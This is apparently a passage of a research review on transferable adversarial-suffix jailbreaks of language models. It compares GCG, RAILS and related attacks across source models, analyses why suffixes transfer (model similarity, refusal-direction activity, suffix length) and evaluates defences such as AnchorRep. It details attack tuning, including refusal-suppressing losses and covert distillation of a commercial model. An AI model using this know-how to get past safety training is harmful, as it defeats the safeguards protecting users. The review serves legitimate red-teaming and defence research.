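| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | −5.4 |
| Claude-1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | +35.0 |
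| Claude-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | +1.8 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | +4.4 |

The figures for the two Vicunas come from the better of two suffixes, while those for the four models come from a single suffix. This favours the smaller source set, so it can't explain the gains on GPT-3.5 and Claude-1. With 388 requests, each difference has a sampling margin of error of up to about 7 points. The gains on GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 are well outside that margin, but the changes on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 are not.

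This margin does not cover differences between runs. There is only one four-model suffix, and another run against the same four models might have produced one that worked better on GPT-4 and worse on Claude-1. Adding the Guanacos changed both the number and the mix of models, and the table has no row for the Guanacos alone. In a separate comparison, Zou and colleagues found the highest average transfer with LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs, which suggests the choice of source models matters too.

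In the paper's headline figures of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 66.0% on PaLM-2, a prompt counts as a success if the attack works with any of the three suffixes or with a fourth made by joining them. Because PaLM-2's answers varied from one try to the next, the team also checked eight answers per prompt for that model and needed only one to be harmful. The figures pool suffixes from both sets of source models, so we can't tell from them which set was better.

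### Nine source sets and 41 requests

Nurlanov and colleagues later compared more combinations, because RAILS can search against models with different tokenizers. They tested suffixes from nine source sets on three closed models. They don't report the number of test requests, but every percentage in their table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 41. These success counts are in brackets below.

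| Source set | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 51.2% (21) | 9.8% (4) | 4.9% (2) |
| Qwen | 70.7% (29) | 9.8% (4) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% (28) | 14.6% (6) | 31.7% (13) |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% (21) | 14.6% (6) | 22.0% (9) |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% (29) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 78.0% (32) | 12.2% (5) | 34.1% (14) |
| Llama 2 + Qwen | 78.0% (32) | 14.6% (6) | 46.3% (19) |
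| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% (34) | 12.2% (5) | 51.2% (21) |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% (25) | 22.0% (9) | 41.5% (17) |

Seven of these rows happen to cover every combination of Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen. Averaging the rows with the same number of source models gives the three models equal weight, so the averages reflect how many source models were used and not which ones.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
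|---|---|---|---|
| One (average of three sets) | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| Two (average of three sets) | 76% | 13% | 38% |
| Three (one set) | 83% | 12% | 51% |

Success rises with each added model on GPT-3.5 and Gemini but stays flat on GPT-4. The three-model set also succeeds on more requests than the best single source on GPT-3.5 (34 against 29 for Qwen) and on Gemini (21 against 13 for Llama 2), so avoiding a bad source does not fully explain the gain. These results are better evidence for extra source models than the 2023 table, although they also have weaknesses.

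One weakness is that the searches against several models used more compute. They ran for 600 to 1,000 steps and evaluated every candidate on every source model, while searches against one model ran for 400 to 600 steps. A three-model search therefore used 3 to 7.5 times as many evaluations as a single-model search. The transfer table also gives no range for repeated runs.

The scoring is also generous. RAILS makes separate suffixes for each request, keeps up to 20 that work on the source models, and counts a success if any of them works on the target. If each suffix had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 20 would work on 64% of requests. Nurlanov and colleagues report the effect of extra tries only when Llama 2 was both source and target, and there it was about 2 points. The effect could be much larger on an unseen model, since the suffixes have not already worked on that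 model. A larger source set may therefore have produced more varied suffixes without making the typical one any better.

No single source set achieved all three results in the paper's main table, which are 82.9% on GPT-3.5, 22.0% on GPT-4 and 51.2% on Gemini. The text lists Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen as the sources, but the full breakdown shows that this set reached only 12.2% on GPT-4. The 22.0% comes from the set with Llama 3, which did worse on the other two targets.

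### Different tokenizers or different families

Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that optimizing across tokenizers is "the key driver of transferability". Their two-model sets allow a rough check of this claim, because Llama 2 and Vicuna share a tokenizer and Qwen uses a different one.

The pair of Vicuna and Qwen succeeded on three more requests than the pair of Llama 2 and Vicuna on GPT-3.5, and on the same number on GPT-4 and Gemini. The pair of Llama 2 and Qwen succeeded on three more than Llama 2 and Vicuna on GPT-3.5, one more on GPT-4 and five more on Gemini. Of the two mixed pairs, only Llama 2 and Qwen has a noticeable advantage, mainly on Gemini.

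The pattern is clearer with Llama 2 alone as the baseline. Adding Vicuna gained one request each on GPT-3.5 and Gemini and lost one on GPT-4. Adding Qwen gained four requests on GPT-3.5, six on Gemini and none on GPT-4. This fits the claim about tokenizers, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a closely related source model should add little, whatever its tokenizer. Vicuna is closely related to Llama 2, whereas Qwen comes from another company and differs in architecture details, training data and tokenizer. Separating the two explanations would require testing unrelated models that share a tokenizer, or related models with different tokenizers.

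Success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0% when Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 as a source model. The paper describes this as adding a model with another tokenizer, but the number of source models stayed at three while the number of tokenizers rose from two to three. The table below gives the results of this swap with 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples.

| Target model | Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen |
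|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% (69% to 91%) | 61% (46% to 74%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12% (5% to 26%) | 22% (12% to 37%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% (36% to 66%) | 41% (28% to 57%) |

On GPT-4, the number of successful requests rose from five to nine with the source set that included Llama 3. Both source sets were tested on the same requests, so the result most favourable to Llama 3 would be that its set succeeded on the same five and four others. Even then, if the two sets were equally good, all four differing results would favour the same set one time in eight. The loss of nine requests on GPT-3.5 is stronger evidence than this gain of four.

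GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same tokenizer in the paper's analysis, so a change that helps on one and hurts on the other must depend on something besides how the target splits text. Qwen's vocabulary already contains 99% of GPT-4's tokens, so adding Llama 3 brought in few new ones.

As further support, Nurlanov and colleagues measured what share of a suffix's tokens stay the same when another model's tokenizer splits it. The average over six tokenizers was 84.0% for suffixes optimized on several source models and 81.1% for suffixes optimized on one. Most of this difference comes from Baichuan2, which was neither a source nor a target in the transfer table. Without it, the averages are 88.9% and 87.9%. A one-point difference is too small to explain why success on Gemini more than doubled when the number of source models rose from one to three.

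RAILS may still owe its advantage to working across tokenizers, in the sense that this lets an attacker combine unrelated models.

### Adding relatives of the target

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied a case where the attacker knows more about the target. A company fine-tunes an open chat model and keeps the result private, so the attacker has the original model but not the fine-tuned one. The team fine-tuned each of eight open models on five datasets and tested suffixes on the fine-tuned models.

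One of their comparisons is close to a direct test of adding a source model. They ran GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat alone and against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B together, then tried the suffixes on the five fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The rates below are averages over those five targets.

| Test requests | Llama 2 alone | Llama 2 + Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| HarmBench | 25.0% | 38.4% |
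| MaliciousInstruct | 12.6% | 30.2% |

The gain of 13 to 18 points is similar on all three benchmarks, but it may not all come from Vicuna. The two-model attack follows the original GCG setup. If that setup included optimizing on many requests at once, some of the gain could come from the extra requests. The 2023 results on Llama 2 showed that a suffix optimized on 25 requests can do much better than suffixes made for one request each.

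The same pair, Llama 2 and Vicuna, did far worse on targets from other families. On AdvBench it succeeded less than 3% of the time on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and even the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The team also attacked each group of targets using only the model they had been fine-tuned from. This single source beat the pair in six of the seven other groups, often by a wide margin, such as 30.0% against 2.8% for Qwen2.5. The exception was DeepSeek, where the pair reached 19.0% and the single source 17.2%.

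Tan and colleagues also varied the number of models in their own attack, which uses the extra models differently. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the open model and records which suffixes still work on them. A simple classifier then learns which direction in the original model's activations separates suffixes that transfer from those that don't. The search for a new suffix uses only the original model and rewards moving its activations in that direction.

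When the suffix was optimized against one fine-tuned version, the attack succeeded on 59% of requests on a held-out version of Llama 2. The success rate rose to 65% with two versions and 67% with three. The main experiments used four and reached 69% on the same target. The returns appear to diminish, and the team concludes that a small, diverse set is enough.

The evidence for levelling off is weak, however. The test used 100 requests, so the third model added only two, and the models were added in only one order. On a different target, swapping one of three fine-tuned versions for another changed the result from 76% to 72%, a larger change than adding the third model made in the first test. All the models also descended from one original, so the theory would predict small gains from adding more of them. Their losses are never summed, so the result is only an analogy for joint optimization.

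### One source model and one request

A suffix optimized on one source model can do more than the 2023 experiments suggested, and any benefit from using several models has to be measured against that baseline. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, reported that a suffix optimized on one model and one request can be both universal and transferable. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) expanded the work.

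The team took 50 AdvBench requests and five open models, and ran GCG separately on each pair of request and model. They then tested every suffix on all 50 requests and all five models, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge. On Llama 2, a suffix worked on the request it was optimized for 34% of the time, but the best of the 50 suffixes worked on 88% of the 50 requests. They also tested the suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

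| Source model | Each suffix on its own request | Best of 50 suffixes on all 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Llama 3 | 10% | 50% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 8% | 54% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 24% | 92% |

Transfer depended heavily on the target model. No suffix worked on more than 10% of requests to GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. Among the open models, the best suffixes optimized on other models worked on 26% to 100% of requests to Vicuna and the two Mistral models, but on at most 4% of requests to Llama 2 and Llama 3. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which Vicuna or Mistral model some of the figures belong to, so only the range is reliable.

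Selection also raises the best-of-50 figures, because the team chose the best suffix after seeing how all 50 did on the target. That takes 2,500 answers from the target for each source model. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes were strongly universal and transferable, so an attacker who picked one at random would usually get a weaker one. In a stricter test, the team chose one Llama 3 suffix using the original requests and tried it once on each of 50 new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 20% of them. When the team tried all 50 suffixes on each new request, at least one worked on 70% of the requests. The same suffixes therefore give a success rate of 20%, 50% or 70%, depending on how the experimenter selects suffixes and counts successes.

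Suffixes vary in strength partly by chance. When Huang and colleagues restarted GCG with ten random seeds, the strength of the suffix from a given request varied considerably. The request also mattered, since the five requests that had originally given the best suffixes gave significantly better ones over the ten restarts than the five that had given the worst.

It is harder to credit the 2023 results to the use of several source models because the four-model suffix had a 47.4% attack success rate on GPT-3.5, about the same as the best of 50 suffixes optimized on Llama 2 alone. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different requests and judges. At the 2023 settings, 50 searches with one model and one request take 12.8 million evaluations, half the maximum for the joint search with four models.

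Improving the loss can also raise transfer more than adding source models. The team added a term to the GCG loss that penalizes activity in the direction associated with refusals inside the source model. With Llama 3 as the only source, this raised success on the 50 new requests from 20% to 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0% to 30% on GPT-4 and from 2% to 22% on GPT-4o. By comparison, adding the Guanacos in 2023 raised success by at most 35 percentage points.

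*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* reports high transfer from Llama 2 alone or Vicuna alone to several other open models and to GPT-3.5.

An attacker can also combine source models after the search instead of during it. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) pooled 1,686 GCG suffixes optimized against Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and trained a small network to generate more like them. They argue that pooling dilutes suffixes that exploit one model's safety training and leaves more of what the model families have in common. At least one of several generated suffixes worked on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% of requests to GPT-4o.

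The argument for pooling is plausible, but the experiment was not designed to test it. The three families contributed unequal numbers of suffixes, and Rajput and Subramanyam leave the effect of the mix to future work. The GCG suffixes they compare against came from a single Llama 2 model, so the comparison varies both the method and the source models.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would measure whether a suffix optimized against several models together transfers better than the best suffix found by optimizing against those models one at a time, with the same amount of computation for both approaches.

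A joint search over four source models uses as much compute as four single-model searches with the same requests and number of steps. To compare the two approaches at equal compute, an experimenter could run four separate searches, one per model. This is a stronger comparison than giving one single-model search four times as many steps, because long searches can make transfer worse. The experimenter could then test each suffix on the three source models it was not optimized against, using held-out requests, and keep the best one. This uses all four models and needs no access to the target. The joint search should get a similar selection step, such as choosing among suffixes saved at different points in the run.

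**Balanced source sets.** The experimenter should test every combination of the four models, as the RAILS table does for three. There are four single models, six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four. Each model then counts equally in the average for each set size. All the sets should use the same search method, which must work across different tokenizers if the models don't share one.

**Several seeds.** A single run per source set cannot separate the effect of the set from luck. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the ASR of suffixes from the same source set varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two sets, the experimenter would need

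2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 10² ≈ 35 runs per set.

A four-model search takes roughly 18 hours on one H100, by the earlier estimate, so 35 runs would take about 630 hours. Averaging over all the sets of a given size means each set needs fewer runs, but two or three runs in total are too few unless the effect is very large.

By the same kind of calculation, telling a 30% success rate from a 40% one takes about 350 requests if the two suffixes fail independently. The 388 requests used in 2023 were enough for this, but 41 are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 30 points or more. Adding requests doesn't make up for too few runs, because it only makes the measurements of the same suffixes more precise. The requests must be new, and each result should be reported with an interval. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), a study of attacks that hide instructions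 in the data a model reads, gives 95% Wilson intervals for the transfer of a single universal suffix.

The main score should be the ΔASR of a single suffix, chosen without using the target model and tried once per request. A count of the requests on which at least one of several suffixes succeeds can be a useful second score if every source set contributes the same number of suffixes. If larger source sets improve only this second score, they are making the suffixes more varied rather than individually better.

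The experimenter should choose the targets before running any searches and report results on all of them for every source set, so that nobody can pick out only the best result from each set. Open models are preferable for the main comparison because their weights don't change, whereas a company can update a commercial chatbot during the experiment. Some targets should have a close relative among the source models and others should have none. If success rises with the number of source models even on targets with no relative among them, the number matters, not just the added models' similarity to the target.

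## What predicts whether a suffix carries over

Comparing source sets can show that a suffix transferred to one target model but not another, but it rarely explains why. To explain the difference, researchers have studied how similar the source and target models are and how a suffix changes a model's activations. One team also retrained models to make them less like others, then tested whether suffixes still transferred.

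### Similar models and the same jailbreaks

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and counted the prompt as successful on a target model if at least one answer scored 0.5 or higher.

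To measure representation similarity, the team gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its activations at the last token, about four fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt in each model, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbours found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one, with both counts totalled over all prompts. A score of 0.28 means that the models share about 44 of a prompt's 100 neighbours on average. This method works even for models with different numbers of dimensions, and using harmless prompts prevents refusals from affecting the measurement.

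The team then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. They used the AUROC, the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC was never low for pairs of very similar models, but for dissimilar pairs it varied widely and was sometimes high. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related when both models had at least 14 billion parameters.

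The AUROC can be high even for a target that almost no prompt breaks, as long as the few prompts that succeed were strong on the source, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The team chose the layer for the similarity measure because it predicted transfer best, which probably inflates the result a little. Most of the 33 strategies are techniques such as role play, translation and encodings, so this part of the study provides little evidence about suffixes in particular.

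### Training a source on the target's answers

Zou and colleagues had already suggested that suffixes from Vicuna transferred to OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Their results only partly fit this explanation. Suffixes optimized on Vicuna models alone worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on the Claude models, as expected. But they worked almost as often on Google's PaLM-2, which had no such connection to Vicuna. PaLM-2 may have been easier to break for other reasons, or its responses may have been scored more leniently.

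In a separate comparison, suffixes optimized against LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average transfer, which fits the idea that training data matters. That idea predicts that these suffixes would transfer especially well to Claude, but an average over several targets can't show whether they did.

Angell and colleagues tested the idea directly on three pairs of models from different families, using distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, along with 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The teacher never received a harmful request, so an attacker could do the same with a commercial model without arousing suspicion.

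Distillation raised the similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student, Qwen2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distilling between two Llama models barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they already shared much of their training.

Transfer from student to teacher improved in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes optimized on the student, at every level of source strength the team checked. For the GCG attack, they first edited the student's activations to remove its tendency to refuse, then used its answer to the harmful request as the target text in place of "Sure, here is".

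Angell and colleagues conclude that greater similarity causes greater transfer. Their experiment shows that distillation increases transfer, but distillation also teaches the student to word its answers like the teacher and may change which jailbreaks are strong on the student. Another reason for caution is that similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. The team attributes this to measuring similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. A stricter test would distil the same student from an unrelated teacher and check that transfer to the first teacher did not also rise.

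### A correlation that changes sign

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, measured similarity differently and looked only at suffixes. They ran GCG on 20 open models, optimizing each suffix for one model and one request, then tested the suffixes on the other models.

Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It starts with a table for each model that records how close that model's activations are for every pair of requests. CKA then compares the two tables. Suppose that requests A and B are about hacking and request C is about poison. If both models place A and B close together and C far away, their CKA is high, even if the activations themselves look nothing alike. Writing K₁ and K₂ for the two tables, after subtracting averages, the formula is

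CKA = Σ K₁(i, j) · K₂(i, j) / √( Σ K₁(i, j)² · Σ K₂(i, j)² )

where each sum runs over all pairs of requests *i* and *j*. A value of 1 means that the models arrange the requests in the same way, and a value near 0 means that their arrangements have nothing in common.

The team used a rank correlation to compare CKA and three related measures with the transfer rate averaged over both directions. The correlation is +1 if more similar pairs of models always have more transfer and −1 if they always have less.

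| Similarity measure | Pairs within a family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Share of one model's activations predictable from the other's | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| Agreement on the ranking of distances between requests | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Agreement on how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie | +0.57 | −0.30 |

These correlations come from 13 of the 20 models, which form three families with 26 within-family pairs: six models related to Mistral, five grouped with Llama, and Qwen with Yi. The team left out Hermes-2, another Mistral relative, because its suffixes broke the related models far more often than theirs broke it. Including it lowers the CKA correlation within families to +0.78.

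The study's full table of transfer rates suggests that similarity correlates positively with transfer within model families and negatively between them because some targets are much easier to break than others. Taken alone, the correlations would suggest an odd way to choose a source model, which is to use the most similar model in the target's family or, if none is available, the least similar model from another family.

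Suffixes from every source worked on 60% to 82% of requests to NeuralChat, a Mistral relative, and on at most 1% of requests to Llama 3. The Mistral models are very similar to one another, with CKA values of about 1.00, and are generally easy to break. The 15 pairs within this family have transfer rates between about 30% and 76%, compared with 1% to 19% for the other 11 within-family pairs. If similarity only separated these two groups, the correlation would still be around +0.73.

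The same difference can produce the negative sign, because the dissimilar pairs contain the weaker targets and so have more transfer. Ten of the cross-family pairs join a Llama-type model with Qwen or Yi. These score 0.72 to 0.84 on the distance-ranking measure, and their transfer rates average 8%. The other 42 include a Mistral-type model. They score 0.08 to 0.14, but their transfer rates average 27%. In these pairs, suffixes transferred to the Mistral-type model worked 44% of the time, and suffixes transferred from it worked 10% of the time.

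An attacker usually has one target and wants to know which source to use, so it is more useful to compare sources on the same target. These averages come from the same table of transfer rates and exclude suffixes optimized on the target itself.

| Target model | Sources from the Mistral family | All other sources |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 73% | 74% |
| Zephyr | 57% | 56% |
| Starling | 54% | 44% |
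| OpenChat | 49% | 42% |
| Mistral | 32% | 27% |
| Solar | 21% | 16% |
| Hermes-2 | 13% | 13% |

Optimizing a suffix on a model from the target's own family adds at most 10 points to its success rate, while success rates differ by 60 points between targets. Similarity helps most clearly when the two models are nearly copies of each other. Starling and OpenChat rank the distances between requests almost identically, and suffixes from either one jailbroke the other on 73% to 78% of requests, about as often as they jailbroke the model they came from. The "highly similar" vision-language models showed the same pattern with images.

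The table of transfer rates has no row for requests without a suffix, so some of these rates may have little to do with suffixes. NeuralChat, for example, may answer many harmful requests with or without one. Using ΔASR would remove this baseline difference between targets and might show the effect of similarity more clearly.

The AUROC that Angell and colleagues used is less open to this problem because it ranks prompts on one target at a time, so a weak target does not automatically raise it. Their evidence that similarity matters is therefore stronger than the +0.91, though it mostly concerns other kinds of jailbreak. Together, the two studies support including a close relative of the target in the source set, if one exists. Several such relatives would also resemble one another, so each one after the first would add less, according to the formula for correlated sources.

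### What a suffix does to the activations

Even on one model, some suffixes work on far more requests than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* tries to explain this with the refusal direction, which is a model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. Earlier work found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

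Write *v* for the refusal direction, scaled here to length 1, *a* for the activation at the end of a harmful request, and a′ for the activation when a suffix follows the request. The study uses three measures:

- Refusal connectivity, a · v, is how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, is how far the suffix moves the activation away from refusal.
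- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

In an invented two-dimensional example, let *v* be (1, 0) and suppose a suffix moves the activation from (5, 1) to (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

For each of four models, the team ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimized for, or 990,000 combinations per model. They used a regression to estimate how each measure relates to success when the other two stay at their averages. The numbers below are changes in the log-odds of success for a rise of one standard deviation in that measure.

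| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | +3.05 | +3.45 | +3.61 | +1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | +0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | +0.53 |

Suffix push is the most consistent of the three predictors. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 37 on Llama 2. Requests that activate the refusal direction strongly are harder to break on three of the models. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, which is positive on two models and negative on the other two.

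A suffix is only slightly more likely to carry over to requests that resemble the one it was optimized for. Similarity between requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success on every model, while the three activation measures and their interactions explained between 19% and 69%. A suffix that works on a request about malware therefore has nearly as good a chance on an unrelated request as on a similar one, if it pushes the model far enough away from refusal.

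These results do more to describe the state of a model that is about to comply than to explain why it complies. The activations come from the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. Low activity in the refusal direction at that point may closely reflect the decision to comply, which would make its link to compliance unsurprising.

Most of the study tests whether a suffix works on new requests to the same model, which is called universality. Its test of transfer between models covers only Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5, all three measures were significant predictors, and the pattern resembled the one within Qwen2.5. In the other direction, so few suffixes worked that none of the measures was significant in the regression.

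To test for a causal effect, the team added a term to the GCG loss that rewards suffix push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six weights for this term raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% on 40,000 combinations of request and suffix, while the two largest weights lowered it to about 1%. A similar term for the orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% on 2,000 combinations. The relative gains are large, but they start from a very low base, and picking the best of six weights afterwards exaggerates them somewhat. Huang and colleagues got much larger gains with a related penalty on refusal activity.

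Rewording the requests had a weaker effect. Versions that activated the refusal direction more strongly were slightly harder to break, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

Activations can also help predict transfer between closely related models. Tan and colleagues used classifiers like the one in their attack to predict which jailbreak prompts would work on a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 that the classifiers had not been trained on. From about the 15th layer onwards, the predictions were about 75% accurate or better. The significance of that accuracy depends on what share of the prompts worked, since always guessing the more common outcome can also score well. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning preserves much of the relevant structure in the activations, and that an attacker can find it using the public original model.

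### Longer searches and longer suffixes

If a search can fit quirks of its source models, more optimization should eventually make the suffix worse on other models while still improving it on the sources. Zou and colleagues saw this in one of their runs, where transfer peaked midway and then fell. The suffix with the lowest loss on the source models may therefore not transfer best.

Suffix length has a similar effect. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, while suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They think longer suffixes overfit the source model's attention patterns or the way its tokenizer splits text. The number of possible suffixes supports this explanation. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² suffixes of 5 tokens and about 10²⁷⁰ of 60 tokens, so a search for a long suffix has far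 more ways to exploit one model. But long suffixes may also transfer worse simply because the gibberish confuses the target model, as joined suffixes did with GPT-4.

Wertheizer and colleagues varied the number of GCG steps on Mistral. They optimized suffixes on ten requests and tested them on the same model with eight others.

| GCG steps | Average loss | ASR on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
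| 25 | 2.40 | 31.2% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
| 200 | 1.38 | 33.8% |
| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

Running the search for fifty times as many steps raised the success rate by 6 points, or five more successes among the 80 combinations of ten suffixes and eight requests. Success doesn't fall as the search goes on, which suggests wasted effort more than overfitting. The result is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because Mistral might have answered many of these requests after a random string or with no suffix.

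Another experiment by the team points more clearly to overfitting. Among 15 suffixes from five source models, those with a loss of at least 1.5 worked on 71% of new requests to Mistral, and those with a lower loss worked on 46%. But the suffixes came from different models and requests, and either difference could affect both the loss and the success rate. In the step-count experiment, which kept the model and requests the same, suffixes with a lower loss succeeded slightly more often.

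These Mistral results are all about whether a suffix carries over to new requests, and they don't hold for better-defended models. In the same kind of test, suffixes worked on less than 1% of new requests to Llama 3 and Vicuna, and on about 5% of those to Qwen1.5-14B. The evidence that suffixes overfit to a source model comes from the other two studies, each of which reports one pattern but no experiment to explain it.

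### Making a model less like the others

If shared representations cause transfer, changing a model's representations should prevent it. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence, also called AnchorRep, on this idea. It trains a small add-on to the defended model's weights, using 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes. The main term in its loss is the CKA between the defended model and an unchanged model called the anchor, so training makes their representations less similar. For Mistral, the anchor was Qwen1.5-7B.

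Pushing alone garbled the model's answers to harmless prompts, so the loss has other terms. These keep activations and answers on harmless prompts close to the original and move activations on harmful requests towards refusal. For most of the models, they also train the model on written refusals.

The team tested five defended models with about 2,000 suffixes, about 100 from each of the 20 source models, and checked the results by hand. The last two columns, one for each benchmark, show the change in how often each model refused harmless requests that sound sensitive.

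| Defended model | ASR before | ASR after | Wrong refusals, OR-Bench (points) | Wrong refusals, FalseReject (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% | 1.1% | +4.1 | −8.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% | 0.0% | +6.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.4% | −7.7 | −4.4 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.0 | −5.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 1.1% | 1.0% | +6.2 | +1.0 |

Suffixes rarely worked on four of the five models even without the defence, so the evidence that it helps comes mainly from Mistral, where the drop in successful attacks is far too large to be chance.

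Whether it came from making Mistral less similar to other models is a separate question. The team retrained Mistral with different weights on the CKA term and kept the rest of the loss the same.

| Weight on the CKA term | CKA with the anchor, harmful requests | ASR from other models' suffixes | Wrong refusals, OR-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 |
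| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 |

Without the CKA term, which pushes the model away from the anchor, Mistral stayed about twice as similar to the anchor as the chosen version did, but still no suffix transferred. The rest of the loss, which trains the model to refuse, was enough to block them. Keeping the CKA term but removing the training on written refusals let 6% of the suffixes through, more than any other change the team tried. The CKA term seems to matter mostly for keeping the model usable, because the version without it refused many more harmless requests.

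Other results also suggest that the defence makes Mistral harder to attack in general. Three existing defences that use no anchor reduced transfer to Mistral to between 1% and 2%, though they garbled 10% to 34% of its answers to harmless requests. Using an unchanged copy of the defended model as its own anchor also gave some protection. When GCG was run directly on the defended Mistral, the defence reduced its success from 76% to 40%. A direct attack doesn't need to transfer, so a defence that only removed what Mistral shared with other models should not have weakened it.

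The experiment therefore shows that changing how a model processes harmful requests can stop transferred suffixes, but not that the suffixes had worked because the models were similar. Distillation comes closer to testing that explanation, because the student models received no new training on how to handle jailbreaks.

The defence is much less effective against an attacker with access to the defended model. GCG still succeeded on 54% of requests to the defended Vicuna. An attack that changes the model's input embeddings, without having to find real tokens, succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 86% of requests to Qwen. TAP, which has a language model reword the request, succeeded on 58% of requests to both the original and the defended Mistral. On a second set of harmful requests, the success rate of suffix attacks on Qwen rose slightly after the defence, from 5.4% to 6.4%.

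The team also hasn't tested the defence against a single suffix optimized jointly on several models, which is the most relevant attack here. In its "ensemble" test, the team optimized suffixes separately on Mistral and Qwen and kept the one with the lower loss for each of 25 requests. None worked on the defended Llama 3, but almost nothing had worked on the undefended one either. The team acknowledges that an attacker who optimized against both the defended model and its anchor might get around the defence.

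Training takes 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU and does not slow the finished model down. Finding settings that work takes more effort. The final method took about 300 training runs to develop, and changing any one of the five loss weights for Mistral pushed at least one measure of usefulness outside the team's limits. For Llama 3, when the CKA term was applied one layer earlier, 13% to 22% of suffixes worked, depending on their source, compared with at most 2% at the chosen layer.

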